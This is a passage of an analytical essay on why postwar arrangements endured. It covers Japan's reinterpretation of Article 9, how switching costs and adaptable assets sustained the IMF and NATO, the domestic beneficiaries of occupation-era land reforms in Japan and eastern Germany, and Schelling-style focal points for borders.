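At first Japanese leaders took the ban literally. They began to speak of a right of self-defence only after General MacArthur affirmed one in his New Year's message of 1950, according to The Diplomat (2015). That summer, with American troops leaving for Korea, he ordered the government to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida still told parliament in March 1952 that armed forces, even for self-defence, would require a constitutional amendment. In July 1954 Japan created the Self-Defense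 Forces without amending the constitution. By December the government held that the minimum force needed for self-defence did not count as "war potential". The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the forces are constitutional.

The ban on collective self-defence, which means fighting for another country that is under attack when Japan is not, lasted much longer. From 1972 the government's lawyers, in the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, maintained that Article 9 ruled it out. The United States pressed for a change, and in April 2007 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced a panel of experts to reconsider the question (Martin 2007, *The Case Against Revising Interpretations of the Japanese Constitution*). Abe resigned that September, but after returning to office he put a diplomat who favoured the change in charge of the bureau, and on 1 July 2014 the cabinet adopted a new reading. Japan may now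 use force to defend a close partner under attack if the attack threatens Japan's survival, no other means will do, and the force is the minimum necessary. Parliament wrote this into law in 2015.

### Does a new reading save the old text?

Reinterpretation is often said to preserve a text by giving people who want it changed much of what they want, so that they press less hard for an amendment. This explains the text's survival only if they would otherwise have changed the text or abandoned the institution.

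Japan fits the first two steps well. The LDP has wanted to revise the constitution since its foundation in 1955, and by then the country already had an army in all but name. Japan fits the third step only partly. Abe proposed amending Article 9 in 2017, three years after his cabinet had reinterpreted it, and his party is still trying to amend it, but its demands have shrunk. The LDP's 2012 draft would have replaced the ban on armed forces with a "national defence force", whereas its current plan keeps the ban.

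The last step is the weakest, because the LDP and its allies did not hold two-thirds of both houses until 2016, so an amendment would probably have failed before then whatever the cabinet said about Article 9. Voters' attachment to the constitution was another obstacle. *Amending the Constitution*, an essay on Nippon.com, adds that the document specifies unusually little about political institutions, so less of it needs amending. At the UN, the ratification rule is enough to explain why the wording has lasted.

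Reinterpretation better explains why governments kept using institutions whose texts they could not fix. If giving Beijing the Chinese seat had required an amendment, Taiwan's government could have blocked it indefinitely by refusing to ratify it, and the UN would have gone on excluding more than a fifth of humanity. If every abstention by a permanent member had counted as a veto, the Security Council would have passed far fewer resolutions. Governments might have accepted that, but they would have had less reason to bring their disputes to the UN.

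Critics reply that only the wording survives this treatment. Martin's *The Legitimacy of Informal Constitutional Amendment* (2017) argues that a deliberate attempt to get round the amendment procedure, such as Abe's, is illegitimate when it happens, though it may become legitimate over time. Martin's *Change It to Save It* (2017) proposes a formal amendment so that Article 9 will continue to restrain governments. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons for making the claim, likewise says in *'Enemy state clauses' a mirror reflecting Tokyo's dangerous scheme* (2026) that the 2015 laws "hollowed out" the article.

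The wording of Article 9 of Japan's constitution has lasted for 79 years, but the ban on armed forces, as Yoshida understood it in 1952, lasted only about seven years from the day the constitution took effect. The article has still limited Japan's use of force. In the Gulf War of 1991 Japan paid about $13 billion and sent no combat troops, and even the 2014 reinterpretation lets its forces fight for an ally only if Japan's survival is threatened.

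### Who gets to reinterpret

| Change | Who made it | Who opposed it | Who gained most at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention is not a veto, from 1946 | Security Council members | South Africa, in 1971 | The permanent five |
| Uniting for Peace, 1950 | An Assembly majority led by the United States | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| Members must pay for peacekeeping, 1962 | The Assembly and the International Court | The Soviet Union and France | States that wanted UN forces |
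| China's seat, 1971 | An Assembly majority | Taiwan's government and the United States | The government in Beijing |
| Russia's seat, 1991 | Russia, with the others' acquiescence | No member formally | Russia |
| Article 9, 1954 and 2014 | The Japanese government | Opposition parties and many constitutional lawyers | The governing parties |

More states can take part in reinterpreting the UN Charter than can block an amendment to it, and majorities have twice used reinterpretation to defeat a superpower. The United States promoted Uniting for Peace when it had a majority in the Assembly, and other states later used emergency sessions to condemn Israel over US objections. But no reinterpretation has so far taken away a permanent member's power to block a binding Council decision, and the two permanent members that refused to pay for peacekeeping suffered no penalty.

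In Japan, the two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments protects the opposition, but reinterpretation favours the ruling party because it begins in the cabinet, which the LDP has controlled for most of the period since 1955. The courts have mostly declined to interfere. A cabinet that lacks the votes to amend Article 9 can still reinterpret it, and a later cabinet could reverse that decision in the same way.

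## Sunk costs and the cost of replacing an institution

Governments that can neither amend a charter nor reinterpret it to their liking can still leave and build something else. The members of the League of Nations, the body founded after the First World War to keep the peace, did this in April 1946, when they dissolved it in favour of the UN. They had put 26 years of work into the League and had built it a palace in Geneva, finished only in the late 1930s. The UN and the IMF have now lasted three times as long as the League did. Past investment gives nobody a reason to stay in them, but people often cite it to explain why they have lasted, confusing it with three other ideas that do give a reason.

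| Idea | Meaning | Is it a reason to keep an institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | A past cost that nobody can recover, whatever they decide now | No |
| Switching cost | The future cost of moving from the present arrangement to another | Yes, if it exceeds the gain from moving |
| Increasing returns | Benefits that grow as more people use an arrangement for longer | Yes, and more so each year |
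| Adaptable assets | Rules, staff and procedures that can serve new purposes | Yes, even after the original purpose has gone |

### A change that pays back after 15 years

Suppose an institution gives its members benefits worth 10 a year. A better design would give them 12 a year but cost 30 to build. The extra 2 a year would take 15 years to cover that cost. What the members spent on the old institution does not affect this calculation, because they cannot recover it whether they keep the institution or replace it.

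The switching cost of 30 does matter, and it matters more when members are less patient. The new institution brings an extra 2 a year, so a government that looks only ten years ahead expects to gain at most 20 and will keep the old one. If members discount future benefits by 5 per cent a year, the gains take about 28 years to cover the switching cost. At 10 per cent they never do, because an extra 2 a year for ever is then worth only 20 today.

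Members also risk ending up with nothing. Wallander (2000) points out in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, a study of why NATO survived the Cold War, that abandoning an institution reopens the bargaining over its replacement and that states may fail to agree. If members have to dissolve the old institution first, a one-in-six chance of failing to agree cancels the whole gain even if the new one costs nothing to build, since five-sixths of 12 is 10.

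Politicians sometimes defend a project because of what they have spent on it. A minister who closes an expensive institution admits that the money was wasted and may lose votes. Because this harm lies in the future and falls on the minister, keeping the institution can be rational for the minister, though not for the country.

### Why leaving gets more expensive

In the example the switching cost stays at 30. In practice it often rises. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrows from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which a technology pulls ahead of its rivals as people use it, and argues that political institutions often meet them:

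- Setting up is expensive, so it pays to go on using what already exists.
- People get better at using the arrangement with practice.
- Each user gains more when others use it too.
- People back the option that they expect others to back.

The set-up cost of an existing institution is itself sunk. It matters only because a rival would have to pay a similar cost again.

Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one in two to two in three. After a thousand draws, one more ball hardly changes the mix. The proportions settle at a level nobody could have predicted, and the first few draws do the most to determine it. If institutions develop like this, a choice officials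 made in a hurry in 1944 could have more effect than a careful one made in 1964.

In the payback example, suppose the old institution's yield also rises by 0.1 a year as members learn to use it. After ten years it yields 11, and a replacement yielding 12 would then take 30 years to pay back, even if the old one stopped improving.

Pierson thinks "sunk costs" is an unfortunate name for what people have invested in an existing institution. A diplomat who has spent years learning how the Security Council works cannot get the years back, but the skill is still useful and would lose most of its value if the Council closed. A decision about whether to close the Council should take that future loss into account.

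The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Pierson discusses, doubt that people often stay stuck with an inferior option they could have avoided, because investors can profit by paying for the transition to a better one. Pierson replies that this works for products but much less well for institutions. Nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better Security Council, and most politicians do not plan far enough ahead to wait for the returns. His reply is convincing, but the lack of a market also makes it hard to know whether an alternative is better. Real governments have to guess the new institution's yield, which the example sets at 12.

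### Easier to keep than to create

International regimes are sets of rules through which governments cooperate on subjects such as trade or money. In *After Hegemony*, a 1984 book on whether states can cooperate without a dominant power, Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. A regime can therefore survive in conditions that would have prevented anyone from founding it.

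Suppose an institution costs 30 to set up and 3 a year to run, and its founders look 15 years ahead. They will set it up only if they expect benefits of more than 5 a year, since they need 2 a year to recover the set-up cost and 3 to cover the running cost. Once it exists, members gain by keeping it as long as the benefits exceed 3 a year. If the benefits fall to 4, members will still keep the institution, even though they would not found it today.

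Wallander accepts this argument but finds it incomplete, because it does not predict which institutions will survive. The Warsaw Pact had also been costly to create, but its members dissolved it in 1991. She adds that it is too easy, in hindsight, to infer from an institution's survival that governments thought it worth keeping.

Her own explanation depends on what an institution's assets (its norms, rules and procedures) can do. Some assets are specific to one purpose, and others are general enough to serve many. She argues that when a threat disappears, an alliance should shed the assets that suited only that threat, and that it will survive if its members can use the rest to deal with the problems they now face.

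NATO's nuclear strategy and the large forces it kept in West Germany were useful only against a Soviet attack, but its permanent council, joint military command and common equipment standards could support almost any operation. NATO also had arrangements to stop its members from fearing one another. West Germany, for example, joined in 1955 on condition that it would not create a general staff, which in effect left its forces under NATO's commander.

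After 1990 NATO's members cut what they had built for the Soviet threat. The United States reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO's deployed shorter-range nuclear forces fell by 80 per cent. The members kept the council and the command and used them for air strikes and then a peacekeeping force in Bosnia. One official told Wallander that without common standards "the nozzles would not fit" when the allies tried to work together.

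This matches her prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. She relied on NATO documents and on interviews with 15 American officials and one analyst, and people who have run an organisation may overrate its procedures. By her own account, inertia and American determination kept NATO going in the first years after the Cold War, before it had adapted much. The Warsaw Pact is also a poor comparison, because most of its members had stayed under threat of force and would probably have left however useful its procedures were. Its end is evidence that sunk costs do not save an alliance, but not that adaptable assets would have saved this one.

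### Did institutions make American power acceptable?

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) gives another reason why the allies stayed. A state that wins a major war, he argues, can dominate the others, abandon them, or tie itself and them into common institutions. In 1945 the United States was so strong that Western Europe had reason to fear both domination and abandonment. By accepting agreed rules, the United States limited how freely it could use its power, and weaker states accepted its leadership in return. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. He thinks it worked because the main parties were democracies, whose commitments are more believable. He also argues that increasing returns then made the order harder to replace.

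Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes his theory hard to judge, because it gave the same countries another reason to cooperate. He therefore relies heavily on the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had gone and the United States led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries. Theories based on the balance of power predicted that the allies would drift away from the United States or combine against it, but they did neither.

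The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *The Rules-Based International Order* that institutions mattered far less than Ikenberry claims and could even be destabilising. He attributes the peace in Europe to a political understanding with Moscow, reached under President Kennedy, that kept West Germany non-nuclear. He grants that NATO made the American commitment to Europe firmer than a unilateral promise would have been, but denies that the alliance did much to restrain the United States.

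Trachtenberg's best evidence comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1962. American officials consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviet side cut off access to West Berlin, but they were prepared to act alone, and the United States had set up its own military command in Europe so that it could. The allies did defeat some American plans. In 1954 France refused to ratify a treaty for a European army that the Eisenhower administration strongly wanted. Trachtenberg explains that Washington could not build a counterweight to Soviet power without European cooperation, which gave the Europeans influence whatever NATO's rules were.

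Ikenberry and Trachtenberg disagree about why Washington gave way. If it did so simply because it needed its allies, NATO was little more than the place where they objected. Ikenberry is right if an agreed procedure led American officials to drop plans they could have carried out alone. The Berlin planning favours Trachtenberg, since the allies most needed an effective restraint when there was a risk of nuclear war.

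The understanding with Moscow that Trachtenberg describes can explain why nobody fought over Germany in the 1960s, but not why the allies kept NATO after the Soviet Union collapsed. He suggests that a Europe responsible for its own defence may again be worth considering, which implies that NATO has outlived the conditions that made it necessary. But its survival does not prove Ikenberry right. The allies may have stayed because American protection was cheaper than providing their own, a reason that would hold even if NATO put no limits on Washington.

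### The IMF after fixed exchange rates

The IMF is a better test because it survived the end of its main policy, the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. The system did not work as designed until the end of 1958, when the main European countries made their currencies convertible. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 governments had given up trying to restore fixed rates.

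The system's main flaw was that governments had no workable way to adjust exchange rates. A country with higher inflation than its partners imported more, exported less and ran down its reserves. It could devalue, but governments found that humiliating, and countries with surpluses did not want to raise the value of their currencies because that would hurt their exporters. The United States was in the hardest position. Other countries held dollars on the understanding that they were as good as gold, so devaluing meant breaking a promise, and the United States did not have enough gold to pay everyone who might ask. Instead of devaluing, it restricted investment abroad. American leaders came to regard the system as a straitjacket, according to Trachtenberg.

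This lock-in held the strongest member, largely through fear of the switching cost. Robert Roosa, a former US Treasury official, argued in 1967 that floating rates, which markets set from day to day, would put "a wall of currency uncertainty" around every country and invite economic warfare. The economist Milton Friedman, who debated him, expected floating to make trade freer. Events bore out Friedman's prediction. World imports and exports together rose from 22.5 to 23.8 per cent of output between 1960 and 1969, and reached 61.5 per cent in 2008.

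Trachtenberg concludes that the end of an institution can produce order. The trade figures cannot prove this, because higher oil prices, cheaper shipping and the opening of China also raised them. But they show that Roosa greatly overestimated the cost of change. Governments have only such estimates to rely on, so an exaggerated cost can deter them from replacing an arrangement as much as a real one.

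When fixed exchange rates ended, the IMF lost the main job its founders had given it, but its members gave it others. The 1978 amendment made floating legal after most large members had been in breach of the Articles for five years. It also required the IMF to oversee members' exchange-rate policies and raised the voting threshold for later amendments. From 1982 the IMF lent to Mexico and other countries that could not repay foreign banks, and in the 1990s it lent to formerly communist states.

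Switching costs explain better than sunk costs why the IMF outlived the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Sunk costs cannot explain the difference, because governments had created both at the same conference. Nixon could end gold sales with an announcement, and currency markets could then set exchange rates without a treaty, but replacing the IMF would have meant negotiating contributions and votes among more than a hundred countries. Fixed rates had also become a recurring burden on the United States, while the IMF cost it little to keep.

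Wallander did not study the IMF, but her distinction fits it. The table of official exchange rates was useless once currencies floated, but the IMF's staff of economists, shared pool of currencies and right to examine members' finances could help with almost any payments crisis. American power also mattered, because the United States had a veto over amendments and found the IMF useful. But the United States also brought down the exchange-rate system, so its power alone does not explain why that system ended and the IMF survived.

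The members of both NATO and the IMF kept the organisation itself (its membership, voting rules, staff and procedures) but gave up the policies it had been built to carry out. The organisation was easy to maintain, hard to renegotiate and useful for more than one purpose.

Borders do not fit this pattern, because they have no staff or procedures that governments can turn to a new use. Much of the burden of moving a border falls on the people who live beside it. After 1945 Poland settled several million of its citizens on the German land east of the Oder–Neisse line. Each farm they took over and each school they opened made the old border harder to restore.

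## Groups at home that gained from occupation reforms

Occupation reforms can create defenders, as the new Polish border did among the families who settled behind it. An outside power imposes a reform that gives specific people something valuable. After the occupiers leave, those people resist any attempt to take it back, so foreign troops are no longer needed to keep the reform in place.

Beneficiaries can protect a reform only if they know what they gained from it and each gained enough to make defending it worthwhile. They also need votes or an organisation that can influence whoever could undo the reform. The number of defenders needed depends on the rules. A simple majority in parliament can repeal an ordinary law, but if a change needs two-thirds, just over a third of the members can stop it.

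### Japan's land reform

In April 1946 about 29 per cent of Japanese farmers owned no land, and another 38 per cent rented part of what they farmed. Rent was commonly half the crop or more. Parliament passed the main land reform law that October under orders from MacArthur's headquarters, and most of the transfers took place between 1947 and 1949. Wolf Ladejinsky, an American adviser, openly said the aim was to win farmers over as allies against communism.

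Under the rules described in *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025), a landlord could keep at most one hectare, and landlords who lived elsewhere had to sell everything. The government bought this land and sold it to the tenants who worked it. It set the price of rice paddies at 40 times the cash rent of 1945. Prices in general then rose about fourteenfold in two years, so by the end of 1947 the fixed price was worth only about three years' rent in 1945 money. Elected commissions in each village decided which land to transfer, and tenants held five of the ten elected seats. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from 45.9 to 9.9 per cent.

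To see how this affected voting, Chiang and colleagues compared 6,408 villages, towns and cities in the 1955 general election, allowing for how each had voted in April 1947, just before the transfers began. Where the share of households receiving land was 24.5 percentage points higher, the two main right-wing parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. In an average locality, where 49 per cent of households received land, the right would have gained about three points. Its average share had risen by 13 points since 1947, so the reform accounts for perhaps a quarter of the increase.

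As a check, Chiang and colleagues used the amount of flat land in each place to predict how much land changed hands, because flat areas had long had more tenants. This method gave estimates four to six times as large, enough to explain nearly all of the right's gains or more than all of them. Flat places probably differed from hilly ones in other ways that influenced votes, so the smaller estimate is safer.

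In a 1955 survey, tenant farmers' sons were also more likely than other men their age to prefer the right-wing parties. This suggests that the effect spread within families, but it cannot show that the effect lasted, because the survey was done only about six years after the reform ended.

Chiang and colleagues think the shift happened because people who had acquired land wanted political stability to protect it. Gratitude does not explain it, because all the main parties had supported the reform and a Socialist prime minister was in office when the transfers began. The evidence for the stability explanation comes from Taiwan, which carried out a similar reform in 1953. In surveys decades later, people in areas where more households had received land were more likely to agree that opposition parties made politics chaotic. Taiwan was a one-party state for much of that time, so the finding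 may not apply to Japan.

Former landlords challenged the purchase price in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1953. They then lobbied for money, and parliament voted them a payment in 1965, but they never came close to getting the land back. *Why the farm vote still matters in Japan*, from the government-backed research institute RIETI, explains that a farmland law made permanent the principle that farmers should own the land they work. Agricultural cooperatives organised the farm vote for the LDP, which the two main right-wing parties formed by merging in November 1955. The LDP depended on former tenants, so it could hardly side with their former landlords.

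The election system also helped. *Cultivating Rice and Votes* (Horiuchi and Saito) argues that farmers had more to gain from mobilising votes when each district elected several members, as most did until the electoral reform of 1994. Meanwhile the number of farmers was shrinking, partly because of the land reform. *Land Ownership and Development* (Kitamura, 2018) finds that the new owners adopted labour-saving machinery, which allowed their children to leave for the cities.

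### Who defended Japan's constitution

Farmers who had gained from one occupation reform helped to elect the LDP, which wanted to rewrite the constitution, itself an occupation reform. The constitution's main defenders were the Socialists, the Communists and the labour unions. The occupation had legalised the unions, and the constitution guaranteed their right to organise and bargain.

Article 96 of the constitution requires an amendment to win the votes of two-thirds of all the members of each house, then a simple majority in a referendum. In the election of February 1955, the two Socialist parties won 156 of the 467 lower-house seats, barely more than the third needed to block an amendment. According to the smaller estimate by Chiang and colleagues, land reform had reduced the Socialists' vote share by about three percentage points in an average locality. The Americans had therefore created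 a group of voters who nearly left the Socialists without that third.

The two-thirds rule is only part of the reason the constitution has not been amended. Parties that favoured some kind of revision held two-thirds of both houses from 2016 to 2019 and again from 2022 to 2024, but they never submitted an amendment. They disagreed about what to change, and their leaders probably feared losing the referendum. Voters had already shown their caution in 2013, when Abe proposed letting a simple majority of each house initiate amendments and dropped the idea after polls showed that voters opposed it.

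The LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026, but Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, warns against reading this as support for revising the constitution. Voters broadly favour stronger defences but do not share the party's view that Article 9 needs amending. Governments have reinterpreted the article, so defences can be strengthened without amending it.

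The proposal furthest along in late 2026 concerns emergencies. It could extend lawmakers' terms during a disaster or armed attack, or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The parties discussed an outline before the parliamentary session ended in July, but Japan Today reports that the LDP has not set up a committee to draft the articles. The LDP has also brought its next convention forward to February 2027, which leaves Takaichi less time to meet her target.

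About 14,000 people rallied outside parliament to defend the constitution on 3 November, the 80th anniversary of its promulgation, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). The next day an LDP member told the upper house's constitutional commission that it was "extremely abnormal" that the public had never voted on revision. The Constitutional Democrats and the Communists spoke against the LDP's plans.

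Support from the people who gained explains the survival of the constitution less well than that of land reform. Union members benefited directly from the constitution, as did women, whose legal equality it guarantees, but no one gained anything as definite as a plot of land. Its defenders succeeded partly because they needed relatively few seats in parliament to block an amendment.

### Land seized in the Soviet zone of Germany

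In September 1945 German authorities in the Soviet zone, under Soviet supervision, began seizing all farms of more than 100 hectares, and smaller ones whose owners they classed as war criminals or leading Nazis. They took 7,112 large estates and 4,728 smaller properties, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 26 October 2004* (2004). Together with state land, the seized land came to about 3.2 million hectares, roughly a third of the land in use. The owners often had only hours to leave and could not appeal. Labourers, refugees and poor farmers received 2.1 million hectares in small plots, for which they paid the value of one year's harvest. The rest remained mostly in public hands.

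Unlike Japan's former tenants, the new owners in eastern Germany could not sell, lease or mortgage their land. Many of the plots were too small to be profitable, and quite a few of the new farmers soon gave up. The East German government began pushing farmers into cooperatives in 1952, and after a second campaign in 1960 the cooperatives held about 85 per cent of the farmland. By 1990, few of the original beneficiaries or their heirs were farming their own plots. If the reform needed strong defenders to survive, it should have been easy to reverse at unification.

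German History in Documents and Images' *Unification and Property Issues (June 15, 1990)* prints the joint declaration in which the two German governments agreed that expropriations under Soviet occupation, from 1945 to 1949, "cannot be reversed". The Soviet and East German governments saw no possibility of revising them. The West German government acknowledged this "in view of historical developments" and left the question of compensation to a future all-German parliament.

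Under the declaration, by contrast, former owners would normally get back property that the East German state had confiscated after 1949. If an East German citizen had properly acquired the property or the right to use it, the former owner would receive comparable property or money instead.

The unification treaty included the declaration, and a new Article 143(3) in the constitution protected the ban on returning property seized before 1949. Fourteen claimants challenged the ban. On 23 April 1991 the Constitutional Court ruled against them because the Soviet Union had made the ban a condition of unification, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Federal Constitutional Court Rules on Expropriations (April 23, 1991)*. The judges also held that the constitution's guarantee of property did not help the claimants. They reasoned that the occupying power was responsible for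 the seizures, that the seizures were complete, and that by 1990 any claims arising from them were unenforceable and therefore worthless.

Stewart (1991) criticised this reasoning in *“Land Reform” Decision*. The Hague rules of 1907 forbid an occupying army to confiscate private property, and West German law had traditionally treated the Soviet seizures as having no effect on ownership.

### Soviet demands or the new owners?

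The best evidence of a Soviet demand is a diplomatic note of 28 April 1990, in which Moscow insisted that German courts must not review the lawfulness of the occupation powers' measures, above all those on property and land. Germany could still have returned some land without calling the seizures unlawful, so this was not quite a demand that nobody get any back. A contributor to The Spectator (1995) who had interviewed Gorbachev accused Chancellor Kohl of lying about the condition. But Gorbachev was speaking years after the event, and the note makes clear that Moscow asked for something close to what Kohl described.

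Protecting the new owners was a real concern in East Berlin. In March 1990, shortly before the first free election, the East German parliament passed a law giving holders of land-reform plots full ownership. But that concern cannot account for a complete ban on returning land. The declaration allowed the return of property confiscated after 1949, with exceptions to protect people who had properly acquired it, and the negotiators could have done the same for property seized earlier. The ban also covered land that had stayed in public hands, where there was no small farmer to protect.

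A 1992 law in united Germany then required beneficiaries' heirs who had not worked in farming to hand their plots to the state without compensation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that this did not violate the heirs' property rights, according to JUSLINE's summary of the case, *TE OGH 2005/6/30 Bsw46720/99* (2005). The law suggests that protecting the people who had gained from the land reform was not the government's main aim.

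Estonia, by comparison, had left the Soviet Union before it passed its own land law in October 1991, so it did not need Moscow's consent. It chose to restore land to the owners from before the Soviet annexation of 1940, while protecting the legal rights of people then using it. Its motives differed, because it also wanted to show that the annexation had been illegal, but its example shows that a government could both return land to former owners and protect current users.

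Soviet demands therefore explain the ban of 1990 better than the interests of the new owners of 1945, who had done little to save the reform. But they do not explain why the ban lasted after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. By then it was part of the German constitution, and reversing it would have meant giving up land that the state could sell. People farming the land also had an interest in keeping the ban, because under a law of 1994 the state sold them farmland at less than half its market value. Owners who had lost land before 1949 received limited compensation, and those who did not farm locally could buy only what local farmers left.

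### A large lobby that could not move a border

Germans expelled from Eastern Europe made up about a fifth of West Germany's population in the early 1950s. Many came from the land east of the Oder–Neisse line, and their organisations demanded its return. The expellees had votes, state funding, and a party that sat in the federal government from 1953 to 1955, and the large parties competed for their support. Few groups hurt by the postwar arrangements were better placed to press for change, but they did not get the border moved.

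The expellees' votes counted in Bonn, but Poland controlled their former homeland with Soviet support, and West Germany's allies did not want to risk a conflict over it. In 1957 Foreign Minister Heinrich von Brentano admitted privately that the territories were lost for ever, according to Sato (2014), in *Territorial disputes and national identity in post-war Germany*. Politicians could not say this in public because the expellee organisations would have attacked them.

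The expellee lobby was strong enough to delay West Germany's acceptance of the border with Poland. Brandt's government recognised the border only in 1970, in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw. *After the Expulsion* (Ahonen, 2003) traces how the expellee problem continued to hamper West Germany's policy towards Eastern Europe.

Government money also weakened the expellees' demands. Wolff notes in *German Expellee Organizations between “Homeland” and “At Home”* that three of the four main demands in their 1950 charter concerned integration into West Germany. Laws of 1952 and 1953 provided compensation and other help, and the growing economy provided jobs. By 1957 the expellee party had fallen below the 5 per cent of the vote it needed to stay in parliament, because it had won help for its voters and they now had less reason to support it. The expellee organisations focused increasingly on the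 lost homelands, although ordinary expellees cared less and less about them.

### Did beneficiaries save the reforms?

A reform that lasts gains supporters even if it did not need them to survive, because people buy houses, start farms and raise children on the assumption that it will stay. The Oder–Neisse line is a clear example on the German side. In polls that Sato cites, the share of West Germans who accepted it rose from 8 per cent in 1951 to 26 per cent in 1962 and 61 per cent in 1972. The line did not move during those years, so their approval cannot have kept it in place in the 1950s. Sato attributes much of the change to a new willingness to confront Nazi crimes, which made giving up the land seem a step towards reconciliation. The West German parliament endorsed the line by 486 votes to 15 in June 1990, ahead of the border treaty with Poland, according to Blätter's *Entschließungen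 des Deutschen Bundestages und der Volkskammer der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik*.

Japan allows a better test, because its conservative governments undid several American reforms soon after the occupation ended in 1952.

| Reform | Who gained most directly | What it took to undo it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land reform | Former tenants | An ordinary law | Survived |
| Town and village police forces | Local governments | An ordinary law | Replaced by prefectural forces in 1954 |
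| Elected school boards | Local voters and the teachers' union | An ordinary law | Replaced by appointed boards in 1956 |
| Constitution | Union members, women, the left-wing parties | Two-thirds of both houses and a referendum | Never amended |

The police forces were expensive for small towns, and few residents lost much when they closed. The school boards are a more useful example because teachers were well organised and fought hard to keep them. But teachers mostly supported the Socialists, so the LDP could defeat them without losing many of its own voters. It could not have done the same to former tenants, because many of them voted for it. The teachers and their allies were also a minority on the constitution, but they could block amendments because Article 96 requires a two-thirds vote in each house of the Diet.

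This comparison supports the idea that beneficiaries can protect a reform if the government needs their votes or the rules give them a veto. It is weaker evidence about land reform, because no postwar government seriously tried to return the land to the landlords. The conservatives may have been afraid of losing the farmers' votes, or they may not have wanted to restore the landlords anyway. Party papers from the early 1950s might show which, if they record anyone proposing to reverse the reform and being told how many votes the party would lose.

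## Why arbitrary lines attract agreement

In August 1945 no voting rule protected the 38th parallel in Korea, and nobody's farm or career yet depended on it. Soviet troops were already entering the country and could probably have occupied all of it before the first Americans landed in September, but they kept to the parallel. Stalin's motives are disputed, and he was also hoping for a share in the occupation of Japan. But two armies that want to avoid a clash need a line that both will recognise, and the line's fairness or good sense matters little for that purpose.

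### Two commanders with the same map

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its usual form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his problems, two commanders have the same map and cannot communicate. Each wants as much land as possible and must order troops to occupy a line. The armies will fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap, so the commanders avoid a fight only by choosing the same line. Most people who tried the problem chose the river on the map. The river is a focal point, an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious.

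Suppose commanders A and B are dividing land worth 10. A line along the river would give A 6 and B 4, a line through open farmland would give each of them 5, and a fight would leave both with nothing. Each cell shows A's result first.

| | B orders the river | B orders the farmland line |
|---|---|---|
| A orders the river | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A orders the farmland line | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

If A and B both choose the river, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of the farmland line, so the payoffs do not determine which line they will choose. B prefers the farmland line but should still choose the river if the chance that A will do so is above five in nine.

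The river's advantage is actually greater, because farmland offers many possible lines. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will order the river and an 8 per cent chance for each of ten farmland lines, which are each worth 5 to B. Ordering the river is then worth 0.8 to B on average, and ordering any one farmland line is worth 0.4.

Governments can usually talk to each other, as Washington and Moscow did about Korea. Schelling thought that focal points matter even when negotiators can talk, because each has to judge where the other will stop conceding. Haste probably makes focal points matter more. Ordinary maps already showed the 38th parallel, so an order could name it without describing the terrain.

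Sometimes there are two obvious lines. At Potsdam, geography had narrowed the options to two rivers, both called the Neisse, and the choice between them depended on bargaining power. Britain preferred the eastern one, which would have left more of Silesia to Germany. The Americans conceded the western one as part of a bargain over reparations, when Polish officials were already running the land between the rivers.

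### Why a small change is hard to make

Keeping a line is a different problem from choosing one. Once both sides expect a line to hold, a demand from one side to move it slightly makes the other wonder where the demands will end.

Suppose a river separates A from B, each kilometre of land on A's side is worth 1 to A, and A would lose 20 by fighting. B demands a strip 5 kilometres deep. A would give it up if A were sure that B would stop there, but nothing in open country marks the fifth kilometre as the end. If the next obvious stopping place is another river 40 kilometres back, A may expect to lose all 40, and will fight for the first five. B can work this out, so B has reason not to demand the strip. If the second river were only 10 kilometres back, A would give way, because losing 10 would be better than fighting.

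A line can hold long after the reasons for choosing it have gone, even if both sides think it was a poor choice. Small changes are still possible if the two sides trade territory. In September 1945, American and Soviet commanders swapped a few villages between Hesse and Thuringia so that a railway would lie wholly in the American zone. Because each side gave something up, neither had reason to see the swap as the first of a series of demands.

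### New borders that follow old ones

Schelling's theory does not specify which of the many rivers and ridges on a real map negotiators will find obvious. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, propose that negotiators usually settle on an earlier administrative boundary, such as the edge of a province or colony. Choosing one lets them end the bargaining quickly. It also helps later, because officials and residents on both sides already know where the boundary runs.

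Researchers studied the new borders created by secession, partition or force in the twentieth century. They found that these borders followed earlier administrative boundaries, and that nationality and defensible terrain did not explain where the lines ran. Borders that followed earlier boundaries led to fewer territorial disputes later, and those disputes were much less likely to lead to military confrontation.

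A single event such as the Soviet collapse creates many borders at once, so these borders are not fully independent cases. The comparison could also mislead if borders without a precedent cause more trouble for some other reason, so these studies need statistical controls. Violence could easily be one such reason, because an army that takes land by force may stop wherever the fighting ends, and the losing side has a grievance whether or not the new line follows an old one.

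Evidence from trade is consistent with the claim that old boundaries help people coordinate. Carter and Goemans (2017), in *International Trade and Coordination*, found that trade recovered faster and grew more after a border change if the new border followed an older one. They treated effects after year 15 as long-term, but the basic pattern was the same with year 10, 12, 18 or 20. After violent transfers, the recovery also depended on how severe the violence had been.

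### Border minorities and abandoned borders

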